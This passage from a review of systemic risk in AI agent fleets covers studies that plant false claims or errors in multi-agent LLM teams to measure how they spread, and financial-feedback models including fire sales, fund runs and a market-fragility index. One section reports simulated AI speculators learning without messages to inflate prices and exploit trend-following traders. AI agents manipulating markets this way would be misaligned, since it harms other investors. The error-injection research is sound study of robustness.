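The newest experiment avoids the problem with cycles by treating every call to an agent as a separate member. If a drafter writes, a reviewer comments and the drafter revises, that makes three members in a line rather than two in a loop. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use this idea to predict how far an error will change a team's final answer:

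1. Run the same question twice, with and without a planted error.
2. Have another model score how much each agent's input and output changed.
3. Estimate from these scores how strongly each agent passes on a change.
4. Multiply the effects along each path through the workflow, and add up the paths.

If W is the matrix of effects from one call to the next, the last step uses the sum I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ, where L is the length of the longest path. The sum has a finite number of terms, so the method doesn't require errors to die out eventually.

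Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final answer. The method's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. It predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than the regression did, with an average error of about 0.23, against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could therefore use the method to find the more fragile of two workflows, but not to estimate a loss.

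The same study compares showing a factual error to every agent with showing it to only one. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, showing the error to every agent reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Showing it to one agent reduced accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points. In these workflows, a common shock reduced accuracy several times as much as contagion from one agent did.

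### How many links a team should have

Having fewer links between agents slows the spread of both errors and corrections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using six copies of GPT-3.5. They took 500 multiple-choice questions that the group of agents had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. The effect on the group's result was up to 19% smaller in a chain than in a fully connected network. They then gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the group had got wrong, and the effect was 10.5% larger in the fully connected network than in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

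These percentages probably understate the differences. The researchers divided each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, which shrinks the figures most for the full network. If the percentages are relative changes and all agents matter equally, removing this adjustment shows that a wrong answer overturned the team's result less than half as often in the chain, and that a right answer corrected the result on about twice as many questions in the full network.

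The spectral radius could not have ranked these networks, because it was 0 for all of them. Within a round, the agents spoke in a fixed order and read only what earlier agents had written, so even the "full" network had no cycles.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, express the trade-off as two conditions on the number of links. The first is that each agent must have enough neighbours to reach a target level of reliability. Each agent takes a majority vote among its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions, which are all independent and equally likely to be right. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and the vote must be right at least 90% of the time. A vote among 15 opinions is right 88.7% of the time and a vote among 17 is right 90.1% of the time, so each agent needs at least 16 neighbours.

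The other condition is containment, which requires a reproduction number below 1. For a network with spectral radius λ, the reproduction number is

q × τ × λ,

where q is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim after exposure to it. τ is the average number of times that a misled agent exposes each neighbour before correcting itself, which the example sets at 0.12. If every agent has k links, λ equals k.

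| Chance of adoption, q | Reproduction number with 16 links | Links that allow containment | Links that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | fewer than 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 or fewer | none |

Rearranging the links doesn't help in the last row, because the spectral radius is at least 16 in any network where every agent has at least 16 two-way links.

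The reliability condition is fragile because it depends on agents making independent errors. By the formula for the effective number of agents, if the errors have a correlation above about 3%, even all 32 opinions count as fewer than 17 independent ones. Agents that share a model could easily exceed that correlation, and then there might be no solution at any value of q.

### A fixed number of messages

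In the example above, each new link gives a misled agent another full chance to spread its error. Niu and colleagues also consider agents with a fixed message budget. Suppose a misled agent can make 1.8 exposures in total before it corrects itself. With 8 neighbours, each neighbour gets 0.225 exposures on average, and with 30 neighbours each gets 0.06. If q is 1/3, the agent misleads an average of 0.6 others in both cases. The reproduction number is therefore q times the budget and does not depend on the density of the network. The same is true if senders have no limit but each recipient divides a fixed amount of attention among them.

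It isn't obvious which assumption suits language-model agents. Software can easily copy one message to thirty agents, which favours assuming no budget. But an agent that reads thirty reports may give each less weight than if it had read only two.

Density can still affect the size of outbreaks even when it doesn't affect the reproduction number. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven of them adopted the claim. With a fixed budget and a reproduction number of 1.2, the chance of an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links. Without a budget and with q = 1/3, raising the number of links from 16 to 30 increased the reproduction number from 0.64 to 1.2 and the chance of an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%.

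The researchers also tested six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers. They planted a wrong answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it in the first round.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error, on average | Share of exposed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 |

The agents' instructions largely determined these reproduction numbers, which pass 1 as the network gets denser. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% or 90%, and received a wrong report from its neighbour with a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher number and answered "unsure" when they were equal. Agents therefore adopted the error at only two of the six reliability levels, 74% and 78%. Multiplying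 the number of links by one third gives every figure in the middle column without running a model.

Niu and colleagues say that their experiment tests instruction-following and does not estimate how readily agents adopt ordinary errors. On the 12 tasks that continued beyond the first round, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five. It stopped at 33% because it had by then reached every agent whose instructions favoured it.

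### Large numbers from unusual definitions

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studies how preferences, rather than errors, spread between agents. Three agents choose among five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. One agent writes two answers, and another, the evaluator, picks the better one. The writer then becomes slightly more likely to use the winning method and slightly less likely to use the losing one. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how much the writer's preferences have changed and treats this as the evaluator's influence.

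Liu puts these influences into a matrix and interprets a spectral radius well above 1 as a sign that preferences cascade through the team. However, the matrix sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. This adds 1 to every eigenvalue, so nearly any mutual influence puts the spectral radius above 1. Three agents that influenced each other by just 0.01 would have a spectral radius of 1.02.

| Team | Reported spectral radius | Without the self-influence |
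|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a DeepSeek model | 1.391 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, with different instructions | 1.296 | 0.296 |
| The same three models, with neutral instructions | 1.498 | 0.498 |

Liu acknowledges that the threshold works this way and deliberately keeps the 1s. This amounts to a recovery rate of zero in the epidemic equation, because an agent never loses a preference by itself. If preferences fade by more than 39% between exposures, even the team of three DeepSeek agents would not produce a cascade. Liu did not measure how fast they fade.

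Some of the remaining influence is also noise. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the agents' preferences still drifted, and the spectral radius without self-influence was about 0.19. The noise may be larger than that, because the average influence of a coin flip was 0.169, and three agents that all influenced each other by that amount would have a spectral radius of 0.34. Real evaluators from the three different models had an average influence of 0.149, which a statistical test could not distinguish from that of the coin flips (p = 0.589).

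Liu also ran the DeepSeek team with every agent evaluating the others. The variety of methods, measured by entropy, shrank, as the cascade prediction implies, but only by 0.9% to 1.6%.

A much larger study reports even more alarming numbers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied correlated errors.) They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. Their success rates tell a much less dramatic story:

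| Team structure | Reported amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct links | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column divides the team's average failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not be 17.2, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n agents make independent errors and any one error ruins the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The main comparison used teams of no more than four, so under these assumptions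 the ratio could not exceed four.

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 figure as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the text in the agents' logs. That definition is hard to apply to independent agents, because they exchange no messages and the study reports no coordination failures among them. The figure therefore can't measure contagion. Amplification by itself also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

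The study's counts of specific errors are more useful. Agents working independently left out necessary information 24.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% under a coordinator. Adding direct links between the agents raised coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%. A coordinator can evidently catch some errors, but its value depended heavily on the task. It improved the average score in financial analysis by 81% but halved the score in a Minecraft planning task. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the study does not separate the effect of team structure from that of task size.

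### Errors that agents can correct

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies more ordinary conditions. Some agents in its debates read a false passage before answering a question, but none is instructed to mislead the others. The researchers compare each three-agent debate with a majority vote among three agents that answer separately. The same number of agents read the false passage in both setups.

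When only one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote, and on questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. A team may therefore appear to resist errors simply because the other agents outvote the misled one. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate often helped, raising accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over a simple vote.

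These debates perhaps come closest to giving a natural reproduction number. When one agent was given a false passage, the other two switched to its answer an average of 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, depending on the model and task. That is well below 1, although the maximum for a team of three is 2. Some of these switches may have been to a correct answer, because the passage did not always mislead the agent.

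Agents that disagreed with the misled agent adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of any other agent they disagreed with. Speaking order mattered more. Other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

The debates also show that the recovery rate need not be close to zero. In teams of five, between 10% and 36% of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn, even though they could still see the false passage. Since debates lasted three to five turns, this is roughly 3% to 20% per turn. The next table applies the equation from Xie and colleagues to five fully connected agents at different recovery rates, keeping the fitted b of 0.37.

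| Recovery rate per round | bλ/r | Share of agents infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (fitted to the codeword) | 59 | 97% |
| 10% | 15 | 89% |
| 20% | 7.4 | 79% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 54% |

The test of whether bλ exceeds r gives the same result in every row, even though the long-run damage falls by almost half. Recovery matters just as much in the example with 32 agents. If misled agents took twice as long to correct themselves, τ would double to 0.24. With q at 1/3, containing the errors would then require at most 12 links, which rules out the entire range of 16 to 24.

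These results are hard to extend to larger networks because the teams were small. Most of the experiments used three to six agents, and the largest test by Kim and colleagues used nine. A reproduction number measured in such a team depends on how many other agents there are to infect. The chance that an agent adopts an error from a single message is more likely to apply to larger networks, though it too may change when the agent receives thirty messages instead of five.

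The researchers also chose which errors to plant, except for Kim and colleagues, who counted ordinary failures. Becker and colleagues used only false passages that two other models had judged likely to work. On two of their three sets of questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the other false passages. An adoption rate from such a test may be too high for everyday mistakes. It also has to be multiplied by how often agents make mistakes of that kind, which an experiment with planted errors cannot measure.

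## Agents that react to one another

Agents can react to the combined effect of everyone's actions. A map of who sends messages to whom does not show this feedback, and neither does a list of shared models. The size of the resulting loss depends on how many agents react and how strongly.

### Selling that causes more selling

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that the members of a system create through their own reactions. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which made the bridge sway more.

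The standard financial example is a fire sale, in which falling prices force investors to sell and their sales push prices down further. Suppose many funds each hold assets of 100, financed by 90 of debt and 10 of capital, and may not hold assets worth more than ten times their capital. If prices fall by 1%, a fund has assets of 99 and capital of 9, so it may hold only 90 and must sell 9. If selling 1% of the funds' assets lowers the price by 0.05%, these sales lower it by another 0.45%, which forces more sales. Each price fall is 0.45 times as large as the one before, so the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8%.

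If half as much money followed the rule, the factor would be 0.225 and the total fall would be 1.3%. In a market with fewer buyers, where selling 1% of the assets lowers the price by 0.1%, the factor would be 0.9 and the total fall would be ten times the initial fall. Every fund follows a sensible rule, and none has lent to another, so a network of debts would have no links.

This kind of feedback can also stay hidden. If the funds start with assets of eight times their capital instead of ten, none of them has to sell until prices have fallen by about 2.8%, so data from calmer periods would show no sign of feedback. Rama Cont and Eric Schaanning built such thresholds into a stress test of European banks. In their test, forced sales can also hurt banks that never held the assets that fell first.

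A risk measure can cause feedback. When prices fall, measured volatility rises, so a bank's VaR rises too. If many banks have a VaR limit, they all have to sell, which makes prices more volatile. Trading formulas can also cause feedback. Kohli recounts that in October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that called for selling when prices fell.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the feedback took only minutes. According to a report published that September by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a large fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target selling rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

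High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and then began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The higher volume made the selling program sell faster, although the number of investors who wanted to keep the contracts had not grown. A five-second automatic halt in futures trading broke the cycle, and prices began to recover.

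### Following the crowd

Agents can also react to one another directly. Nagaraj and Lee model this by assuming that each agent's loss equals its own loss plus λ times the average loss of the other agents. Here λ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that states how far an agent follows its peers. Let x be the average of the agents' own losses and L the average of their total losses. Averaging over the fleet gives

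L = x + λL, so L = x / (1 − λ).

This is exact for a fleet of any size, because every agent's loss counts equally in the averages that the others follow. The multiplier is 2 at λ = 0.5 and 5 at λ = 0.8. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) derives a multiplier of the same form for financial markets, where the counterpart of λ depends on how many investors use AI.

This multiplier doesn't create tail risk by itself. In fleet A from the first section, 100 agents fail independently, with an average loss of 1 and a 95% ES of 3.4. With λ at 0.5, these double to 2 and 6.8. If the fleet then grows to 10,000 agents, the average loss per agent stays at 0.02, but the ES per agent falls from 0.068 to about 0.024. The agents' own losses average out as the fleet grows, which leaves less variation per agent to multiply. If the agents are exposed to a common shock, however,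 the ES per agent stops falling at a floor, and the multiplier raises that floor.

The result changes if λ rises under stress. Suppose the agents' own losses average 1 every day, and λ is 0.2 on ordinary days but 0.8 during an event with a probability of 1%. The fleet loses 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 per agent on ordinary days and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in the event. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1.25 + 0.01 × 5, or about 1.29. The worst 5% of cases contain the 1% with a loss of 5 and another 4% with a loss of 1.25, so their average, the 95% ES, is 2.0.

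| Very large fleet, average own loss of 1 | Expected loss | 95% ES | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ always 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| λ always 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in a 1% event | 1.29 | 2.0 | 5 |
| The same, in four separate groups | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The same, in ten separate groups | 1.29 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Changes in λ, not its level, create the gap between ES and expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee prove that such a gap exists even if every agent runs on a different model and shares no tools or instructions with the others. The agents share the stressful event, but it changes only how they react to one another, so testing each agent alone would show an average loss of 1 on every kind of day.

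The last two rows assume that agents follow only others in their own group, and that each group experiences stress independently. Nagaraj and Lee admit that this is a strong assumption, because nobody can confine market-wide stress to one group.

The idea that agents follow one another more under stress is still a conjecture, but there is some evidence on how much they do so in general. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test designed for financial professionals. The models relied on their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, however, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable, and they also followed it more often in cases where it wasn't. An operator can therefore change λ by changing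 the agents' instructions.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents could "amplify volatility in stress", according to a person interviewed by Fast Company Middle East. The interviewee also said that the US Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't cover AI agents. Testing Breeden's warning would require measuring λ on both calm and stressful days, because λ could look reassuringly low on calm days.

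### Failures that come in bursts

The multiplier gives the final size of a loss but not how long it takes to develop. A Hawkes process adds the timing. It is a model of events in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. If failures have already happened at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the failure rate at time t is

m + Σ a × exp(−b(t − tᵢ)).

Here m is the background rate, a is how much each failure raises the rate, and b is how quickly that increase fades. Each failure directly causes a/b further failures on average. This is the branching ratio, n, which plays the same role as the reproduction number. If n is below 1, the long-run failure rate is m/(1 − n).

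Suppose a fleet has a background rate of one failure an hour, and each failure raises the rate by a = 2 an hour, an effect that fades at a rate of b = 4 an hour. The branching ratio, a/b, is 0.5, and the fleet averages two failures an hour. If a rises to 3.6, the branching ratio rises to 0.9 and the average to ten failures an hour.

| | n = 0.5 | n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in 100 hours | 200 | 1,000 |
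| Standard deviation | about 28 | about 310 |
| Standard deviation if failures were independent | 14 | 32 |
| Time for the effect of one extra failure to halve | 21 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

Failures cluster, so a fleet with a branching ratio of n = 0.9 has much worse days than its average suggests. Staff also have to deal with each disturbance for longer. With several kinds of failure, each pair of kinds has its own branching ratio, and failures keep multiplying if the spectral radius of the matrix of these ratios is above 1. Nagaraj and Lee use such a process to put their fleet model into continuous time.

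An operator could estimate a branching ratio from a log of failure times, without knowing which agents send messages to which. But failures can also cluster because the afternoon is busier than the morning, and a model that ignores this will overestimate the ratio.

### Runs on a fund

Expectations alone can cause feedback. If investors in a fund think others are about to withdraw their money, each has a reason to withdraw first. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI could make the financial system either more or less stable, depending partly on how strongly such incentives reinforce one another.

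Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested how AI investors behave in this situation. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to redeem their shares immediately for 1 each or wait. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so redemptions hurt those who stay. If W investors redeem, each of the others gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

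where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 others do and 0.79 if 29 others do. Each choice is therefore right if everyone else makes it too. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is.

The researchers compared Q-learning agents with language-model investors. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error. Each keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and experiments less often as training continues. The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model. In each call, the model received a description of the game and made one decision.

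In some runs θ affected how much the fund paid, and in others θ was the chance that the fund paid at all. The average return is the same in both cases, so the risk of default shouldn't affect an investor who cares only about average returns.

| Strength of the fund (θ) | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | Language model, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
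| 0.5 to 0.77 | All redeem up to about 0.56, then all stay | All redeem | Some redeem, some stay |
| 0.77 to about 0.85 | All stay | All redeem | All stay |

When there was default risk, the Q-learning agents ran on a fund that was strong enough to survive a run. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove will then avoid even cold ones.

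At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, while redeeming pays a certain 1. Each default lowers an agent's estimate of what staying pays by a tenth, so five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent then redeems and rarely tries staying again. Such a run occurs only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the agents trained for 500,000 rounds, or about 20,000 for each value of θ if all 25 values came up equally often. A default also affects every agent that stayed, so their estimates all fall together.

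Making defaults milder helped a lot. When investors who stayed received 0.75 even after a default, with the average return unchanged, the Q-learning agents began to stay at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only delayed the runs.

The language-model investors calculated the average return correctly and ignored default risk, but they were harder to predict when both outcomes were possible. Although all of them had the same instructions and the lowest randomness setting, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some assumed that both were equally likely. When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language models settled on a common rule close to the theoretical prediction.

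This result suggests that sharing a model does not necessarily make agents act alike. Thirty calls to one model produced differing decisions, while thirty separately trained Q-learning agents all redeemed because they had learned from the same defaults. But each language-model investor decided only once, without seeing what the others did, so the experiment shows how these investors form expectations but not whether they would join a run that had already started.

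### Speculators who use the feedback

The Q-learning investors would all have been better off if they had stayed. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with studies in which algorithms learn to coordinate for their own benefit. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises two of those studies, both by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji.

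In the first, Q-learning speculators received information about an asset's value and learned to trade on it less aggressively than they would have under competition. This raised their profits but made prices less informative. When there was little random trading, they learned that a sudden price move would provoke aggressive trading from the others, so they held back. When there was a lot, they stopped using aggressive strategies after a few bad results.

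The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives the algorithms the ability to plan. It describes planning as the core technology of agents that pursue long-term goals by anticipating the effects of their current actions. The simulated market also includes traders who buy when the price has risen. After good news, the AI speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's true value, which draws in these traders. The speculators then sell and profit from the fall too. They learn to do this without exchanging messages.

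In the fire-sale example, feedback enlarged a price fall that had an outside cause. Here, agents learn to start the price movement themselves because they know that others will continue it. A measure of how strongly traders follow prices would therefore also indicate how much a planning agent could exploit them.

Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible evidence about real markets, because AI agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one common objection to experiments on people, but the simulated market still has to resemble a real one. Real traders who kept losing money by following prices might stop, which would leave the speculators less to exploit.

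### A simulated market of AI investment agents

Kohli's study from October 2026 goes furthest in turning feedback among agents into a number that a regulator could calculate. It simulates agents that invest people's money in the shares of 20 large US companies. The underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real data from 1990 to 2022, which the simulation reshuffles in blocks averaging 20 days. The agents' trades then move the prices further.

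Each agent goes through four steps:

1. It forms a view of each share, which is partly common to all AI models, partly specific to its provider's model and partly specific to the client.
2. It chooses a portfolio. It updates this choice when the client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large price moves.
3. It applies automatic risk rules every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them when the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
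4. It trades immediately.

With the provider shares described earlier, the views of millions of such agents vary about as much as those of 2.0 independent investors. The main outcome is the tail loss, a 99% VaR defined as the five-day price fall due to the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time.

The tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It grew more slowly than the agents' share because price impact in the simulation depends on the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so doubling the imbalance moves the price only about 1.4 times as far. When Kohli made the impact proportional to the imbalance and gave every agent a risk rule, the tail loss rose from 3.1% at a 5% share to 10.5% at 20%.

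The agents also caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail loss as a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, with the reviews spread over different days. But ordinary volatility rose only slightly, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Agents did the most harm in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, prices fell by another 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, the market's lowest point was slightly higher with the agents than without them, because they sold early and bought back before the end.

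Greater provider concentration did not increase the tail loss. Similar views make agents crowd into the same shares, but to buy one share they usually sell another, so the market as a whole moves little. Market-wide selling came from the automatic rules, which made many agents sell everything at once.

#### The fragility index

Kohli combines four quantities into a fragility index:

Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ).

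Y measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trading, relative to market volume. κ is the feedback factor, corresponding to the 0.45 in the fire-sale example. A regulator could estimate all four without seeing any client's account, but it would need trading totals from the platforms that run the agents.

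To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings. Kohli computed the index from the first half of each simulation and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half. The prediction was fitted on 160 markets and tested on the other 80, where it explained 56% of the variance in the logarithm of the tail loss (R² = 0.56).

| Predictor | R² on the 80 held-out markets |
|---|---|
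| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the feedback factor | 0.56 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Similarity of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

The held-out data come from the same simulation program as the other 160 markets, with the same formula for price impact. The test therefore shows that the index works across many settings of one model, but not that it would predict losses in a real market. Kohli says that converting the index to a percentage loss would need new estimates once data on real agents' trading exist.

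The feedback factor also contributed nothing to the prediction. In these markets κ was usually small, and the prediction came mostly from the size of the agents' trades. Kohli's theory implies that the factor becomes decisive near the point where selling sustains itself, but the test provided little evidence about markets near that point. In one extra experiment, other traders withdrew more sharply under stress, and one of three simulated markets collapsed.

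#### What reduced the selling

Kohli compared possible remedies in pairs of simulations that were otherwise identical, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of five unequal ones | +0.2% |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
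| A temporary cap on agents' trading when it is heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, including proportional price impact. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate cost is possible.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after a large loss, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite. The theory didn't account for most volatility coming from outside the agents' own trading. Slower trading doesn't prevent the agents from all reacting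 to that outside volatility.

### Different models or different rules

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit how many agents depend on one model. Kohli disagrees in the case of market-wide selling and recommends varying the automatic rules instead.

Kohli's result depends partly on which decisions the provider's model affects in the simulation. The model affects only an agent's views of individual shares. Most of the selling comes from a separate rule for cutting risk, which is the same whichever model the agent uses. None of the simulated agents is an actual language model. If real agents used their language models to decide when to sell, agents with the same model might sell together, and using more models might make this less likely.

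In one case, Kohli's own experiments support Nagaraj and Lee. When false bad news reached only the agents of the largest provider, which served 80% of all agents, prices fell by up to 1.05%. When ten providers had equal shares and the news reached only one provider's agents, prices fell by up to 0.19%. Limiting dependence on a single model makes sense as protection against a bad update, an attack or any other fault that stays within one provider.

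Spreading agents across more providers helps much less when every model receives the same false news. In that case, prices fell by 1.22% with today's concentration and 1.28% with ten equal providers, while the combined remedy for the automatic rules reduced the fall to 0.64%. In Nagaraj and Lee's theorem about agents that follow one another more under stress, tail risk likewise remains even if no two agents share a model. To know which remedy a fleet needs, a regulator would first have to find out whether the model or a separate rule makes the decision to sell.

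## What would have to be known about deployed agents

A regulator would need to know whether the model or a separate rule makes an agent sell, along with other facts. Most of the others are just as hard to establish, and an error in just one can change the result severalfold.

### Copies, deployments, models or firms

Suppose two firms run 100 copies of AI agents between them. The first firm has 60 copies that answer customers' questions and 10 that issue refunds, and the second has 30 that process insurance claims. The question-answering and claims agents run on model 1, while the refund agents run on model 2. An analyst could count these agents as 100 copies, three deployments (each is one firm's use of an agent for one job), two models or two firms.

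The table shows three accidents, and at most one happens on any day. A firm counts as affected if any of its deployments is affected, but a model counts as affected only if it is itself at fault.

| Accident | Chance per day | Copies affected | Deployments affected | Models affected | Firms affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update to model 1 | 1% | 90% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong instructions for the refund agents | 3% | 10% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
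| Network outage at the first firm | 1% | 70% | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| **95% ES of the share affected** | | **38%** | **47%** | **10%** | **60%** |

The agents and accidents are the same in every column, but the highest ES is six times the lowest. Counting models gives the lowest figure because a model can work correctly while the agents that run on it are offline or have the wrong instructions.

Agents can also fail together without sharing a model. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), several language-model agents made repeated decisions in simulated financial systems. Failures occurred across model families, so counting the models would not have predicted them.

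Nagaraj and Lee propose a fleet register that would list how autonomous each agent is, whether anyone can reverse its actions, how much it can affect, and which models, instructions, tools and credentials it shares with others. An analyst could group the entries by whatever a given accident affects, and so wouldn't have to settle on one count.

The register would still need a definition of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it repeatedly plans, acts and observes the outcome. It describes an agent as a model, a harness (the software that turns the model's output into actions) and a scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and other services). Two agents with the same model can therefore fail for different reasons, and a register that listed only models would miss faults in a shared harness.

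Regulators have started with AI adoption, which is easier to observe. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set out indicators for tracking it. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in August 2026 that advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026). But regulators can learn little about shared exposure from adoption alone. Both firms in the example have adopted AI, and they would still count as adopters if every deployment used a different model.

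### Connections that exist only during a task

A loan stays on a bank's books for months, so a regulator can ask the bank about it, but an agent may find a supplier's agent, exchange four messages with it and never contact it again.

Missing some of these links can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a fleet's true reproduction number is 1.3, but the operator's logs capture only 70% of the links that failures can use. The operator would calculate 0.91 and expect an average outbreak of about 11 agents. But in a large random network, a single failure would have a 42% chance of starting an outbreak that reached 42% of the fleet. As with small errors in banks' loan data, missing links distort the conclusion most near the threshold.

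A log can also show too many routes by which an error could spread. If agent B messages agent C on Monday and agent A messages agent B on Tuesday, a map of the whole week contains a path from A to C. But an error at A could not reach C through these messages, because B messaged C before A messaged B. The operator needs the time of each message as well as its sender and recipient.

We would have to know how links are distributed among agents as well as the average number per agent. Suppose every agent has four links and each link passes on a failure 25% of the time. A failure that arrives along one link can leave along three others, so it causes 0.75 further failures on average, which is its reproduction number. If half the agents instead have one link and half have seven, the average is still four, but most links lead to well-connected agents and the reproduction number rises to 1.31. Nagaraj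 and Lee expect agents that share tools to be the ones that also talk to each other. They point out that this could raise the reproduction number by concentrating links on a few hubs, or lower it because the two kinds of link overlap. Experiments on teams of five agents cannot determine which would happen.

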